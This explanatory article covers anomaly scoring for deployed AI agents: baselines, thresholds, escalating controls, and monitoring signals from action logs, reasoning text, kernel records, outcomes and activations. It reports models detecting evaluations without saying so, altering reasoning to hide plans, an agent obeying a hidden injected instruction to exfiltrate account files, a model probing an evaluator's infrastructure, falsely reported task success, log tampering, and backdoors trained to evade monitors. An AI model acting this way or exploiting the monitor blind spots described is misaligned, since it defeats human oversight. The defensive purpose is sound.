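# Continuous anomaly scoring of deployed AI systems: baselines, thresholds and automatic escalation of controls

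## What does it mean to score a deployed AI system for anomalies?

Anomaly scoring is a way of monitoring an AI system after its release. An operator records how the system behaves during a period that counts as normal, keeps measuring the same things afterwards, and turns the difference into a number. When the number stays high, software can tighten the controls on the system without waiting for a person. Engineers borrowed the technique from factory quality control and computer security, where it is decades old, but its use on AI systems is much more recent. It matters most for *agents*, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as databases, code or email. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, but an agent can send money or erase files, possibly before anyone reads a log.

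### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. For each invoice, the agent opens an email, reads the attachment, looks up the supplier and the purchase order in a database, compares the amounts, and either schedules a payment or writes to the supplier with a question. It handles 500 of these tasks a day. Each task takes 12 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.

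A *signal* is one measured quantity of a running system, such as tool calls per task or data sent out per hour. The company logs its signals for four weeks, or 14,000 tasks, in which nothing went wrong as far as anyone knows. The distribution it records is the *baseline*. The average alone isn't enough, because a task with 15 calls is unremarkable if the standard deviation is 3 but could be unusual if it were much smaller.

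The *anomaly score* measures how far current behaviour lies from the baseline. The simplest version takes the observed number of calls, x, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

score = (x − 12) / 3

A task with 15 calls scores 1, and a task with 21 calls scores 3. Practical systems combine several signals and look for lasting changes, since one odd task rarely means much. Two old formulas help detect such changes. *CUSUM* is a running sum of deviations that resets to zero whenever it would go negative and triggers an alarm when small deviations add up. *EWMA* is an exponentially weighted moving average, in which recent observations count most.

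Next comes the *threshold*, the score at which an alarm or an automatic action follows. Suppose the company sets it at 3, in either direction. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 1 task in 370 would land that far out with nothing wrong. That is the *false-alarm rate*: how often the score crosses the threshold although nothing has changed. At 500 tasks a day it comes to 1.35 false alarms daily, from a single signal. (Real counts tend to have a long tail on the high side, so the true figure would probably be worse.)

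If a software update makes the agent check every supplier twice, and its average rises from 12 calls to 15, about 1 task in 44 will cross the threshold. The first alarm will then come after 44 tasks on average, or roughly two hours if the agent works around the clock. The time between a real change and the alarm is the *detection delay*. The mean number of observations before an alarm is the *average run length*, which is 370 without a real change and 44 with this one. A higher threshold lengthens both, so a company that raises it to get fewer false alarms will also detect real changes more slowly.

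An alarm can go to a person, or it can trigger *control escalation*, an automatic move to a stricter level of control over the system. Escalation might first log the invoice agent's activity more closely, then remove its access to payments, then stop it. A *circuit breaker* is a more abrupt mechanism that stops a system, or a class of its actions, once some condition holds, and keeps it stopped until a reset.

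Deciding when to relax a control needs as much thought as deciding when to impose it. If a control switched on at a score of 3 and off just below 3, it would switch on and off repeatedly whenever the score hovered there. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting the threshold for relaxing a control lower than the threshold for imposing it, say at 2. The company must also renew the baseline from time to time, because suppliers, invoices and the model all change. Renewal risks *baseline drift*, a gradual change in what the baseline treats as normal, which can eventually include bad behaviour.

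### Why tests before release leave a gap

Developers find many problems by testing models before release, but these tests are not enough, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the tests take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can also produce subtly or even vastly different behaviour from one run to the next.

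Suppose the invoice agent makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 tasks on average. A test with 1,000 invoices has about an 82% chance of missing it. In use, at 500 tasks a day, the agent would make the mistake about once every ten days.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, and disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will carry over to real work.

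Anomaly scoring avoids part of this problem because its baseline comes from real work. But an agent that has misbehaved since its first day will score as normal, because the misbehaviour is part of its baseline. Rao and colleagues also relay the concern that a model may change its behaviour when it detects monitoring, which would spoil the baseline too.

Anomaly scoring can only be one part of oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after incidents. Anomaly scoring is a form of monitoring during use, though its logs will also help investigators reconstruct incidents.

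The field does not seem very ready to run the whole loop, judging by the workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. According to Rao and colleagues, participants asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. One pointed out that the plan for handling a detected anomaly was unclear. These remarks come from a discussion, not a survey of practice, but they suggest that organisations have thought less about how to respond to anomalies than about how to detect them.

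### Rules, classifiers and scores

Anomaly scoring is easy to confuse with other checks available to operators. A fixed rule, such as "never delete records", needs no baseline or statistics. It works on the first offence, and anyone can see why it fired, but it covers only what its writer foresaw. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives the example of a filter that looks for an attachment called "freepics.exe" and misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe".

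A classifier is more flexible. Developers train it on labelled examples of known harms, such as phishing emails or requests for malicious code, and it then estimates whether new content belongs to one of those categories. It may still catch a phishing email that has been reworded, but it can miss a kind of harm that resembles none of its training examples.

An anomaly score needs only a record of the system's own behaviour, not a list of forbidden acts or a collection of harmful ones, so it can detect trouble that nobody has imagined. The NIST guide gives this as the main benefit of anomaly detection. The drawback is that the score doesn't measure whether behaviour is good or bad. Below are five things the invoice agent might do and how a simple check of each type would respond. The anomaly score uses only tool calls, with a threshold of 3.

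| What the agent does | Rule: never delete records | Classifier for phishing in outgoing email | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a supplier's record in a task of 12 calls | Alarm | None | 0, no alarm |
| Emails a supplier a phishing link in a task of 13 calls | None | Alarm | 0.3, no alarm |
| Repeats one database query until the task reaches 60 calls | None | None | 16, alarm |
| Handles an email with four genuine invoices attached, in 45 calls | None | None | 11, alarm |
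| Pays a forged invoice in 12 calls | None | None | 0, no alarm |

An anomaly score measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is. The email with four invoices triggers an alarm even though it is harmless, while the forged invoice causes a loss without raising an alarm because the agent did exactly what it does 500 times a day.

Security staff would call the alarm over the four invoices a false positive because the activity was benign, but the task really did differ from the baseline, so it is not quite a false alarm in the statistical sense. The NIST guide describes a similar case, in which a maintenance job moves large files once a month and so may never occur while the software is learning what is normal. Better statistics can reduce the number of alarms caused by chance, but a person or another kind of check must still determine whether a real novelty is dangerous. This can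 be slow because, as the guide also warns, analysts often struggle to find out what triggered an anomaly alert.

Monitoring more signals would partly help with the forged invoice. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, suggests watching which systems an agent touches. A finance agent in the accounting software is normal, but the same agent in the personnel software may pose a different level of risk. The piece also recommends monitoring whole sequences of actions, because steps that are legitimate one by one can add up to harm. A company could measure how often its agent changes a supplier's bank details and pays that supplier within the hour. But somebody has to think of measuring this, so the approach still needs some of the foresight that fixed rules require.

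### Where the method comes from

The statistical half of the loop began at Bell, where engineers had to bury amplifiers and other telephone equipment underground. Repairs there were expensive, so they wanted fewer failures. In May 1924 Walter Shewhart wrote a memo of about a page that introduced the control chart, a plot of some measurement over time with a limit on either side of the average, typically three standard deviations away. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause. Shewhart argued that the justification for these limits had to come from evidence that they worked rather than from statistical theory.

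He based his limits on the variation of the process, not on what the customer had ordered. A stable factory could therefore still produce scrap, much as the invoice agent can receive an anomaly score of zero while paying a forged invoice.

The chart was slow to detect small changes because, according to course slides from the University of the Aegean, it uses only the current observation and ignores recent history. This caused the 44-task delay in the invoice example, where each task with 15 calls looks ordinary and only a long sequence of them is suspicious. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published CUSUM in 1954 to make use of such sequences. He also defined the average run length, which measured the expense of false alarms when quality was good and how much scrap the factory would produce before anyone stepped in when quality was bad.

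In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning applied the same thinking to computer users. In her model of intrusion detection, software keeps statistical profiles of each user's normal behaviour and treats a departure from them as a possible break-in. The model did not depend on a particular machine or a known weakness, and many later systems built on it. Security firms went on to sell employee profiling as user behaviour analytics, with a baseline for each person's logins, data use and administrative actions.

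Exabeam's executive wants to extend this to AI agents. The company has an interest in the idea, but some of the observations in the TechRadar piece are sound. A clerk who logs in at three in the morning is worth checking, but an agent may legitimately run all night and can call dozens of services within seconds as part of one ordinary job. A baseline made for people would therefore raise alarms constantly, and each agent needs its own.

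The automatic response has a separate origin in software engineering. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes a pattern that Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularized. A program wraps its calls to a remote service in a small piece of code, the breaker, that counts failures. After a set number, five in Fowler's example, the breaker trips, and further calls return an error at once without reaching the service. The simplest breaker then waits for someone to reset it. A more elaborate one lets a single trial call through after a pause. If the call succeeds, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the pause starts again.

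The trial call works because a remote service either answers or does not. For an agent under suspicion, one normal task after a pause is weak evidence of recovery, since most of its tasks looked normal before the alarm too. An automatic reset is therefore harder to justify for an agent than for a web server.

The circuit breaker in an anomaly-scoring loop cuts off what the system can do without changing the model. The term also has an unrelated meaning in AI safety. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a training method that alters a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network, so that the model breaks off when it begins to produce harmful output. That method does not use a baseline of past behaviour.

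## Which signals can be measured while an AI system runs?

So far, the invoice agent's anomaly score has used one signal, tool calls per task. Other measurable signals include the messages the agent writes, the programs it starts, the data it sends over a network, whether it succeeds at its tasks, and the large arrays of numbers its model computes at every step. The table sorts these signals into five families, which differ most in how soon they become available and who could falsify them.

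| Family | What it can reveal | Delay | Cost | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Loops, unusual tools or destinations, sudden spending | Almost none | Very low | The agent's software, and the agent if it can write to the log |
| Written reasoning and messages | Plans and reasons, sometimes before the action | Seconds | One run of a second model per text | The agent, through what it chooses to write |
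| Host and network activity | What the machine executed, whatever the agent reported | Almost none to record, longer to interpret | A few per cent of running time | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Outcomes | Mistakes that looked normal as they happened | Seconds for an error message, weeks for some human corrections | Low for errors, high for human review | The agent, where it reports its own success |
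| Internal activations | Unusual processing inside the model | Almost none for simple methods | Little computation, but full access to the model | Nobody directly, though training can reshape them |

### Actions

An action log has one entry per tool call, with the tool, its arguments, the time and the result. Software can use these entries to compute the mix of tools, the order and rate of the calls, the destinations of emails and payments, and the money spent. The order of the calls needs its own signal because the invoice agent would still make 12 calls in the usual proportions if it began to look up the purchase order after paying instead of before.

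Arguments allow more exact checks. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the rule that every figure an agent asserts must trace to a tool result it received. If the agent schedules a payment of $4,310 and that number appears in no email, attachment or database reply, the agent has probably made it up. The check needs no second model, but it would have to allow for legitimate calculations, such as adding two invoices. It also would not stop payment of the forged invoice, because the amount is printed on it.

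In *Loss of Oversight*, a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor (2026) treats monitoring only an AI system's actions as the minimum. This works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but a payment made by a payment agent doesn't look incriminating.

### Written reasoning and messages

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. If the invoice agent wrote "the bank details don't match, but I'll pay anyway", a reader would learn something the action log could not show. Nobody can read the reasoning behind 500 tasks a day, so operators give it to a second model. That model might return a suspicion score from 0 to 10, which becomes a signal with its own baseline. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this use of one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. Taylor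 rates the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal at present.

The operator has to choose whether the agent waits for the second model's verdict. Waiting slows every step, but if the agent doesn't wait, the payment may go through before the verdict arrives.

The larger problem with using reasoning text as a signal is that the monitored agent writes it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks that asked the model to alter its reasoning. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time. The older GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. These results show that Astra could hide a plan, but not that it would do so unprompted. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text.

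Models also need written reasoning less than they did. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, Astra solved, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An operator can still measure how much an agent writes per tool call, since a sudden drop would itself be unusual. The drop would show that the operator had lost a source of evidence, but not why.

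### Host and network activity

The operating system provides a record of an agent's actions that does not depend on what the agent reports. Its core, the *kernel*, handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to a network. Suppose the agent's own log, the *application log*, contains the entry "run convert_invoice.sh: success". For the same second, the kernel's record might list a shell, a PDF converter, a text-recognition program and a temporary file, followed by a transfer program that sends 48 kilobytes to an address the company has never used. The application log is accurate but omits the suspicious transfer.

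Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports about seven processes (running programs) at the kernel level for every action an agent writes in its log. At that ratio, the invoice agent's 6,000 daily log entries would correspond to 42,000 processes. The figure is a rough one from Sysdig's early experience with a product it sells, and the ratio must depend heavily on the job, since compiling software starts far more programs than a database query does.

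A kernel record is hard to interpret without the agent's instructions, because a script that analyses data and a script that steals it both begin with a program writing to a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore captures both the model's messages and the kernel's events. It links them by checking which program started which, whether an event followed a message within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names or addresses match.

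The tool was tested on a coding agent building a piece of software. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent obeyed it by sending a file of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and a second model used these to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Recording slowed the agent by only 2.9% on average across three ordinary programming jobs, but the detection result rests on a single staged attack.

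A kernel record also covers only one machine. In one of its tests, AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert in AISI's own systems. Operators need alarms on the systems an agent might attack as well as on the one where it runs.

### Keeping logs where the agent cannot write

These records are much less useful if the monitored system can edit them. An agent might accidentally delete a log kept in its working folder while freeing disk space. An attacker who has taken control of the agent through a hidden instruction could make it remove a few lines from the log. The anomaly score would then be normal, and the altered log could become part of the next baseline. Dehghantanha (2026) warns in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that an insider could also disable logging to make a later attack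 easier.

The remedy is to store the log on another machine. A separate program, running under its own account, sends each entry there immediately. The receiving machine accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, and the agent never has a password for it. Numbering the entries shows whether any are missing. The receiving machine should also raise an alarm when entries stop, because an agent with administrator rights might switch off the sending program, even though it cannot alter entries that have already arrived. Sysdig promises a kernel record that a rogue agent cannot tamper with, but for the same reason this is probably true only while the agent lacks administrator rights.

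A log stored safely on a remote machine can still contain false entries, for example if the agent's software reports that it sent no email when it did. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, proposes treating any disagreement between an agent's report and its recorded actions as a detection. This seems right in principle, but each logged action has seven processes behind it, so someone must first establish which extra processes are normal.

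### Outcomes

Errors are the easiest outcomes to count, and agents make many of them. *StateMirror* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to fix software and confirmed 9,595 invalid tool calls among about 120,800 actions, or 8%. About half failed when executed, and the software around the agent rejected the rest. The sample had more than four failed repair attempts for every successful one, so the share of invalid calls may well be lower in ordinary use. The useful signal is the error rate compared with its baseline.

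A rise in refusals can mean that someone is probing the agent with forbidden requests, or that the developer has updated the model. Human corrections are better evidence, but they often come late. The forged invoice, for example, would probably be discovered when the real supplier asks for its money, weeks after the payment.

An agent's own report of success is the least reliable outcome signal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that declare a task complete when it is not, and compared two ways of choosing which records a person should review. One used a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that relies largely on word frequencies, and the other used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. When 10% of the records could be reviewed, the classifier's selection included 72% of the false successes and the judge's included 13%. A random selection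 would have included about 10%. The judge was also about 800 times slower than the classifier.

The classifier had the advantage of being trained for this benchmark, and stronger judges now exist. Half of the records the classifier flagged were false positives. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a more expensive monitor is better.

### Internal activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes in each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers can look for unusual activations without understanding what any of them mean, an approach known as *mechanistic anomaly detection*. They run the model on trusted inputs, record the activations, and fit a distribution to them, usually by computing the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new input with activations x, they then compute the *Mahalanobis distance*:

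D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance extends the score for tool calls to many numbers at once. For example, two activations might each average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both equal 2, the distance is about 2.1. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the distance is about 8.9, because the combination is much more unusual than either value alone.

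Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted the detector to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested it on harder questions with new names from both groups.

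They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The main result is that performance depended heavily on the task. On Llama, the detectors they tried averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.53 on judging sentiment and 0.49 on questions about city populations.

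In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) got better results by measuring how activations change from each layer to the next. They used only 200 clean examples, far too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers per layer vary together. So they scaled each number by its standard deviation, reduced each layer to one distance, and estimated correlations only between layers. Their four models had 28 to 48 layers each. When the combined score crossed a threshold, the system returned a safe fallback message before the model had written anything.

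The monitor detected every text instruction that the researchers hid in emails and coding questions, and 92–100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks. It let through 0.7–4.2% of attacks that used backdoors, which are trained-in behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. These averages exclude two cases, in which the backdoor had also changed the model's ordinary behaviour and about 77% of attacks got through. The monitor added less than 0.1% to the running time.

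The monitor's false alarm rate was between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests, above the researchers' target of 10%. Even at 12.5%, an agent that sends its model 12 prompts per invoice would trigger at least one false alarm on about 80% of invoices if the alarms were independent. The 200 examples must come from the same kind of work the agent does, since a general set was not effective for email or code. When an attacker trained a backdoor specifically to keep the score low, one of three backdoor types got past the monitor 76.5% of the time.

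Distance checks can fail even when an attacker makes no such effort. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained a backdoor that activated whenever a user's biography implied a job as a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, close to guessing. Their own method scored 0.982 but needs much more compute. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's errors on a new input rise and fall with its errors on trusted inputs. They suggest running a distance check with a low threshold on every input, then using their method on the inputs it flags.

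Internal signals also differ in what they track. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods on *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. On one model, a method that measures how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction scored 0.949 on injections that worked and 0.691 on those that failed. A detector trained to recognise injected text scored 0.637 on injections that worked and 0.898 on those that failed. An operator who wants to know whether the agent has been compromised needs the attention method, while the detector is better for counting attempts.

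Simpler signals sometimes work better than activations. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained small classifiers on activations from ordinary runs to predict wrong tool calls. On one model, under an attack that tried to override its system instructions, the classifier scored 0.431, worse than chance, while the model's uncertainty about each token of the tool call scored 0.758. The gap was statistically reliable in only this one of 12 combinations of model and condition, so it is a warning more than a general finding. These results fit Taylor's view that internal methods are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

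### Gaps in coverage

Many organisations do not collect enough of these signals to form a baseline. In a 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, 76.2% of respondents kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half kept them for AI agents (Help Net Security, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*).

Some agents run so briefly that they are hard to measure. One security chief in the survey gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A collector that checks once a minute could miss it. Even a complete record would contain too few observations for a method that needs dozens of tasks to detect a change, so the operator would have to pool records from many agents that do the same job.

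Other agents run behind interfaces that expose few signals. A company that rents a model normally cannot see its activations. In *MI9*, a framework for governing agents, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) note that software that only wraps a model provider's interface exposes mainly actions, whereas some agent frameworks also let a monitor follow planning and memory. A customer who buys a finished agent as a service may see only the outcomes and the access logs of any customer systems the agent uses.

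Subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, make activity harder to attribute. A security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent, several layers down, produced it. Delayed actions are even harder to attribute. If an agent schedules a command for an hour later, the operating system will start it outside the agent's process tree and long after AgentSight's half-second window.

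*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to every program, file and connection that the exchange affects, so a script that runs an hour later still carries it. The tool slowed three programming jobs by 4.5–8.0%. It traced both a scheduled attack and an instruction that one session had left in a file for the next, but nobody has yet measured how often it links the wrong events or misses a link. The labels are stored in the kernel of one machine, so they would presumably not follow a subagent that runs on another company's servers.

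## How is normal behaviour defined for one particular system?

The operator has to decide what counts as normal before logs can be used for anomaly scoring. This mostly means judging which weeks of logs to trust and which tasks to group together. A mistake in either judgement distorts every later score, even if the statistical method is sound.

### Building a baseline

The company with the invoice agent first chooses a reference period, which should be long enough to cover the ordinary cycles of the work. Four weeks include four Mondays but usually only one month-end, so a company whose invoices pile up at the end of the month may need a longer period. The system should also stay the same throughout the period, because a baseline that mixes records from before and after a model change doesn't accurately describe the system's behaviour with either model.

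Next, the company goes through outages, incident reports and supplier complaints from the period and removes the affected tasks. Very recent data is risky to use, since a forged invoice paid last week may not be discovered for another month. If the company also removes every task that merely looks odd, the baseline will be narrower than the real work, and similar harmless tasks will trigger alarms later.

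The company also has to decide what to record. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests signals such as the number of reasoning rounds, how often the agent picks each tool and how often it hands work to a person. It warns that a company tracking only speed and error rates will miss changes in behaviour that don't affect performance. For each signal, the company should store the distribution and not only the average. For tool calls per task, it could count how many tasks took 8 calls, 9 calls and so on.

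A baseline also needs a record of the configuration that produced it. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) examined 2,000 public records of a coding agent and found that different models leave distinct behavioural patterns, so a new model probably needs a new baseline. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points to changes in prompts, tools and policies, and to the memory that some agents carry between tasks. Freezing that memory would keep the agent closer to its baseline, but might remove the reason for having the memory.

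Finally, the company tests the baseline on days it did not use to build it. It could build the baseline from the first three weeks and score the fourth. If that week has 3,500 tasks and the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3 should produce 9 or 10 alarms. If the company gets 60 and finds nothing wrong with those tasks, the baseline is too narrow or the fourth week was different. The company should hold back whole days, not a random selection of tasks. A slow database can affect every task on a given day, and a random split would put some of those tasks in the baseline and some in the test, making the baseline look better than it is.

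### Which behaviour is steady enough?

A signal makes a poor baseline if it varies widely when nothing has changed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation by running six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. To compare two runs, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical lists score 1, and two five-call lists that differ in one call score 0.8.

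The average was 0.87 for the lists of tools. The arguments that the models gave to those tools overlapped less, at 0.69, and the final text was identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Variation in the tools also mattered more. Where the lists were most alike, the models completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% where they differed most. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to success, since much of it was only a different date format or search phrase. (An operator still can't ignore arguments, because a supplier's bank account number is one.)

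Longer tasks leave more room for the order of calls to change, and even the hardest tasks in Yagubyan's test took only about three calls on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general research. The models chose similar types of action each time but varied more in the order, which the researchers call "what but not when". *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems, repeated only six scenarios. Those of one to three steps gave the same outcome in all five runs, while those of more than seven steps were less stable, mainly because some runs never finished. Together, these results suggest that when an agent makes 12 calls per task, its mix of tools will be steadier than the order of its calls.

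### Why the average is not enough

An average can stay the same while the behaviour behind it changes. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which one team updates a model whose output feeds another team's software. The update raises the variance of the output but leaves the average unchanged. Nobody sends a notice because the data format is also unchanged. The second team's software starts to fail intermittently, and finding the cause takes weeks.

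Suppose the invoice agent scores how well each invoice matches the purchase order, and the payment software rejects any invoice that scores below 0.71. In the baseline, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the software rejects about two invoices every three days. If an update doubles the standard deviation to 0.06 but leaves the average at 0.80, the software will reject about 33 a day. An alarm on the daily average would almost certainly miss the change.

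Recording the distribution of scores reveals changes in their spread. With 500 scores a day, the standard deviation typically varies by only about 3% through chance, so a doubling would be obvious on the first day. The doubling would also lower the 1st percentile, the level below which 1% of scores fall, from 0.73 to 0.66.

Averages over different tasks can similarly hide instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent through a benchmark five times, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test points, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. A baseline built only from the overall score would have made this agent look far steadier than it was.

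### Comparing two mixes of tools

A standard deviation does not work for a mix of tools, because the tools are categories and not amounts. A common alternative is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a number for how different two distributions are. To calculate it, first average the two distributions, then measure how far each lies from that average:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

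Here pᵢ is the share of tool i in the baseline and qᵢ is its share now. Suppose an office agent normally spends 60% of its calls on searching, 30% on reading and 10% on sending. Its current mix is 40%, 30% and 30%, so the average mix is 50%, 30% and 20%. The two sums are:

- Baseline: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.0578
- Current: 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) = 0.0467

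The average of the two is a divergence of about 0.052 bits. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) offers a way to interpret this. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose the baseline or the current period, then shows you one tool call from it. You start with one bit of uncertainty about which period it was, and the call removes 0.052 bits on average. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 bit for mixes with no tool in common.

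The divergence does not show which tools changed or, like any anomaly score, whether the change is dangerous. It is symmetric, so an agent whose share of sending calls fell from 30% to 10% would also score 0.052. Rare actions barely change the score. If the agent began to use a deletion tool for one call in a thousand, the divergence would be about 0.0005 bits, although at 6,000 calls a day that means six deletions. A tool absent from the baseline therefore needs its own alarm.

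Sample size matters because two samples from the same source almost never match exactly. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that the measured divergence is above zero on average even when the true divergence is zero. The table gives approximate values for the office agent, assuming independent calls and a very large baseline.

| Calls in the current sample | Average divergence with no real change | Level exceeded 5% of the time with no real change |
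|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 0.0009 | 0.0027 |
| 6,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00018 |

A divergence of 0.052 is unremarkable in one task of 12 calls, but strong evidence of a change in 100 calls. The table's first row is especially rough because the formula needs larger samples. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), a study of credit-risk monitoring, recommends at least 400 observations in each sample. With 200 in each, its test gave false alarms about 4.3% of the time, slightly below the intended 5%.

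In a very large sample, a change can be statistically real but have no practical importance. At 6,000 calls, a shift of about one percentage point of calls from searching to sending is enough to exceed the last figure in the table. Calls within a task also depend on one another, since one search often leads to the next, so the divergence varies more from day to day than the table implies. The operator can allow for both problems by computing the divergence for each held-out day and treating the range of those values as normal.

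Published figures for other agents are not a good substitute for a system's own baseline. *AgentMark* (2026) measured how much a model's distributions over its next actions diverged when it repeated the same tasks. The divergence was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, but over whole runs it was 0.18 in a tool-use benchmark and 0.46 in a simulated household. Chance affects these single-task comparisons much more than it would a day's total, but they show how strongly the normal level depends on the kind of work.

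### One agent, one task type, a fleet or a goal

AWS recommends a baseline for each agent. This makes it easy to notice when an agent departs from its past behaviour, but it works badly if the agent does several kinds of work. Suppose a tenth of the invoice agent's tasks are account reconciliations, which average 45 calls with a standard deviation of 5. The combined baseline then averages 15.3 calls with a standard deviation of 10.4. An invoice that takes 40 calls scores only 2.4 against this baseline and raises no alarm, although it would score 9.3 against a baseline for invoices alone.

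Separate baselines for each task type fix this. They also help with vague requests, which produce more variation than precise ones. In Yagubyan's test, the overlap between arguments was 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 for the others. The drawback is that each baseline has less data, and a task that occurs five times a day gives only 140 examples in four weeks. Someone must also label the tasks. If the agent labels its own tasks, a compromised agent could label an invoice as a reconciliation to get the looser limit.

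A company that runs many copies of an agent can pool their records into a shared baseline, which gives it more data and makes one misbehaving copy easier to spot. But if a model update changes every copy at once, each will still look normal beside the others, so the company also needs a baseline for the fleet as a whole. Suppose the amount of data each of 100 agents sends out in a day has a standard deviation of 10% of its average, and all of them start to send 3% more. Each agent's score, measured in standard deviations, rises by only 0.3. If the agents vary independently, the fleet's total has a standard deviation of 1% of its average, so the fleet's score rises by 3.

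Companies can miss a problem that spans several groups of agents when a different team monitors each group. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of customer-support agents and account-management agents that each stay within their own baseline. Both monitoring teams report normal operations, and neither compares its data with the other's.

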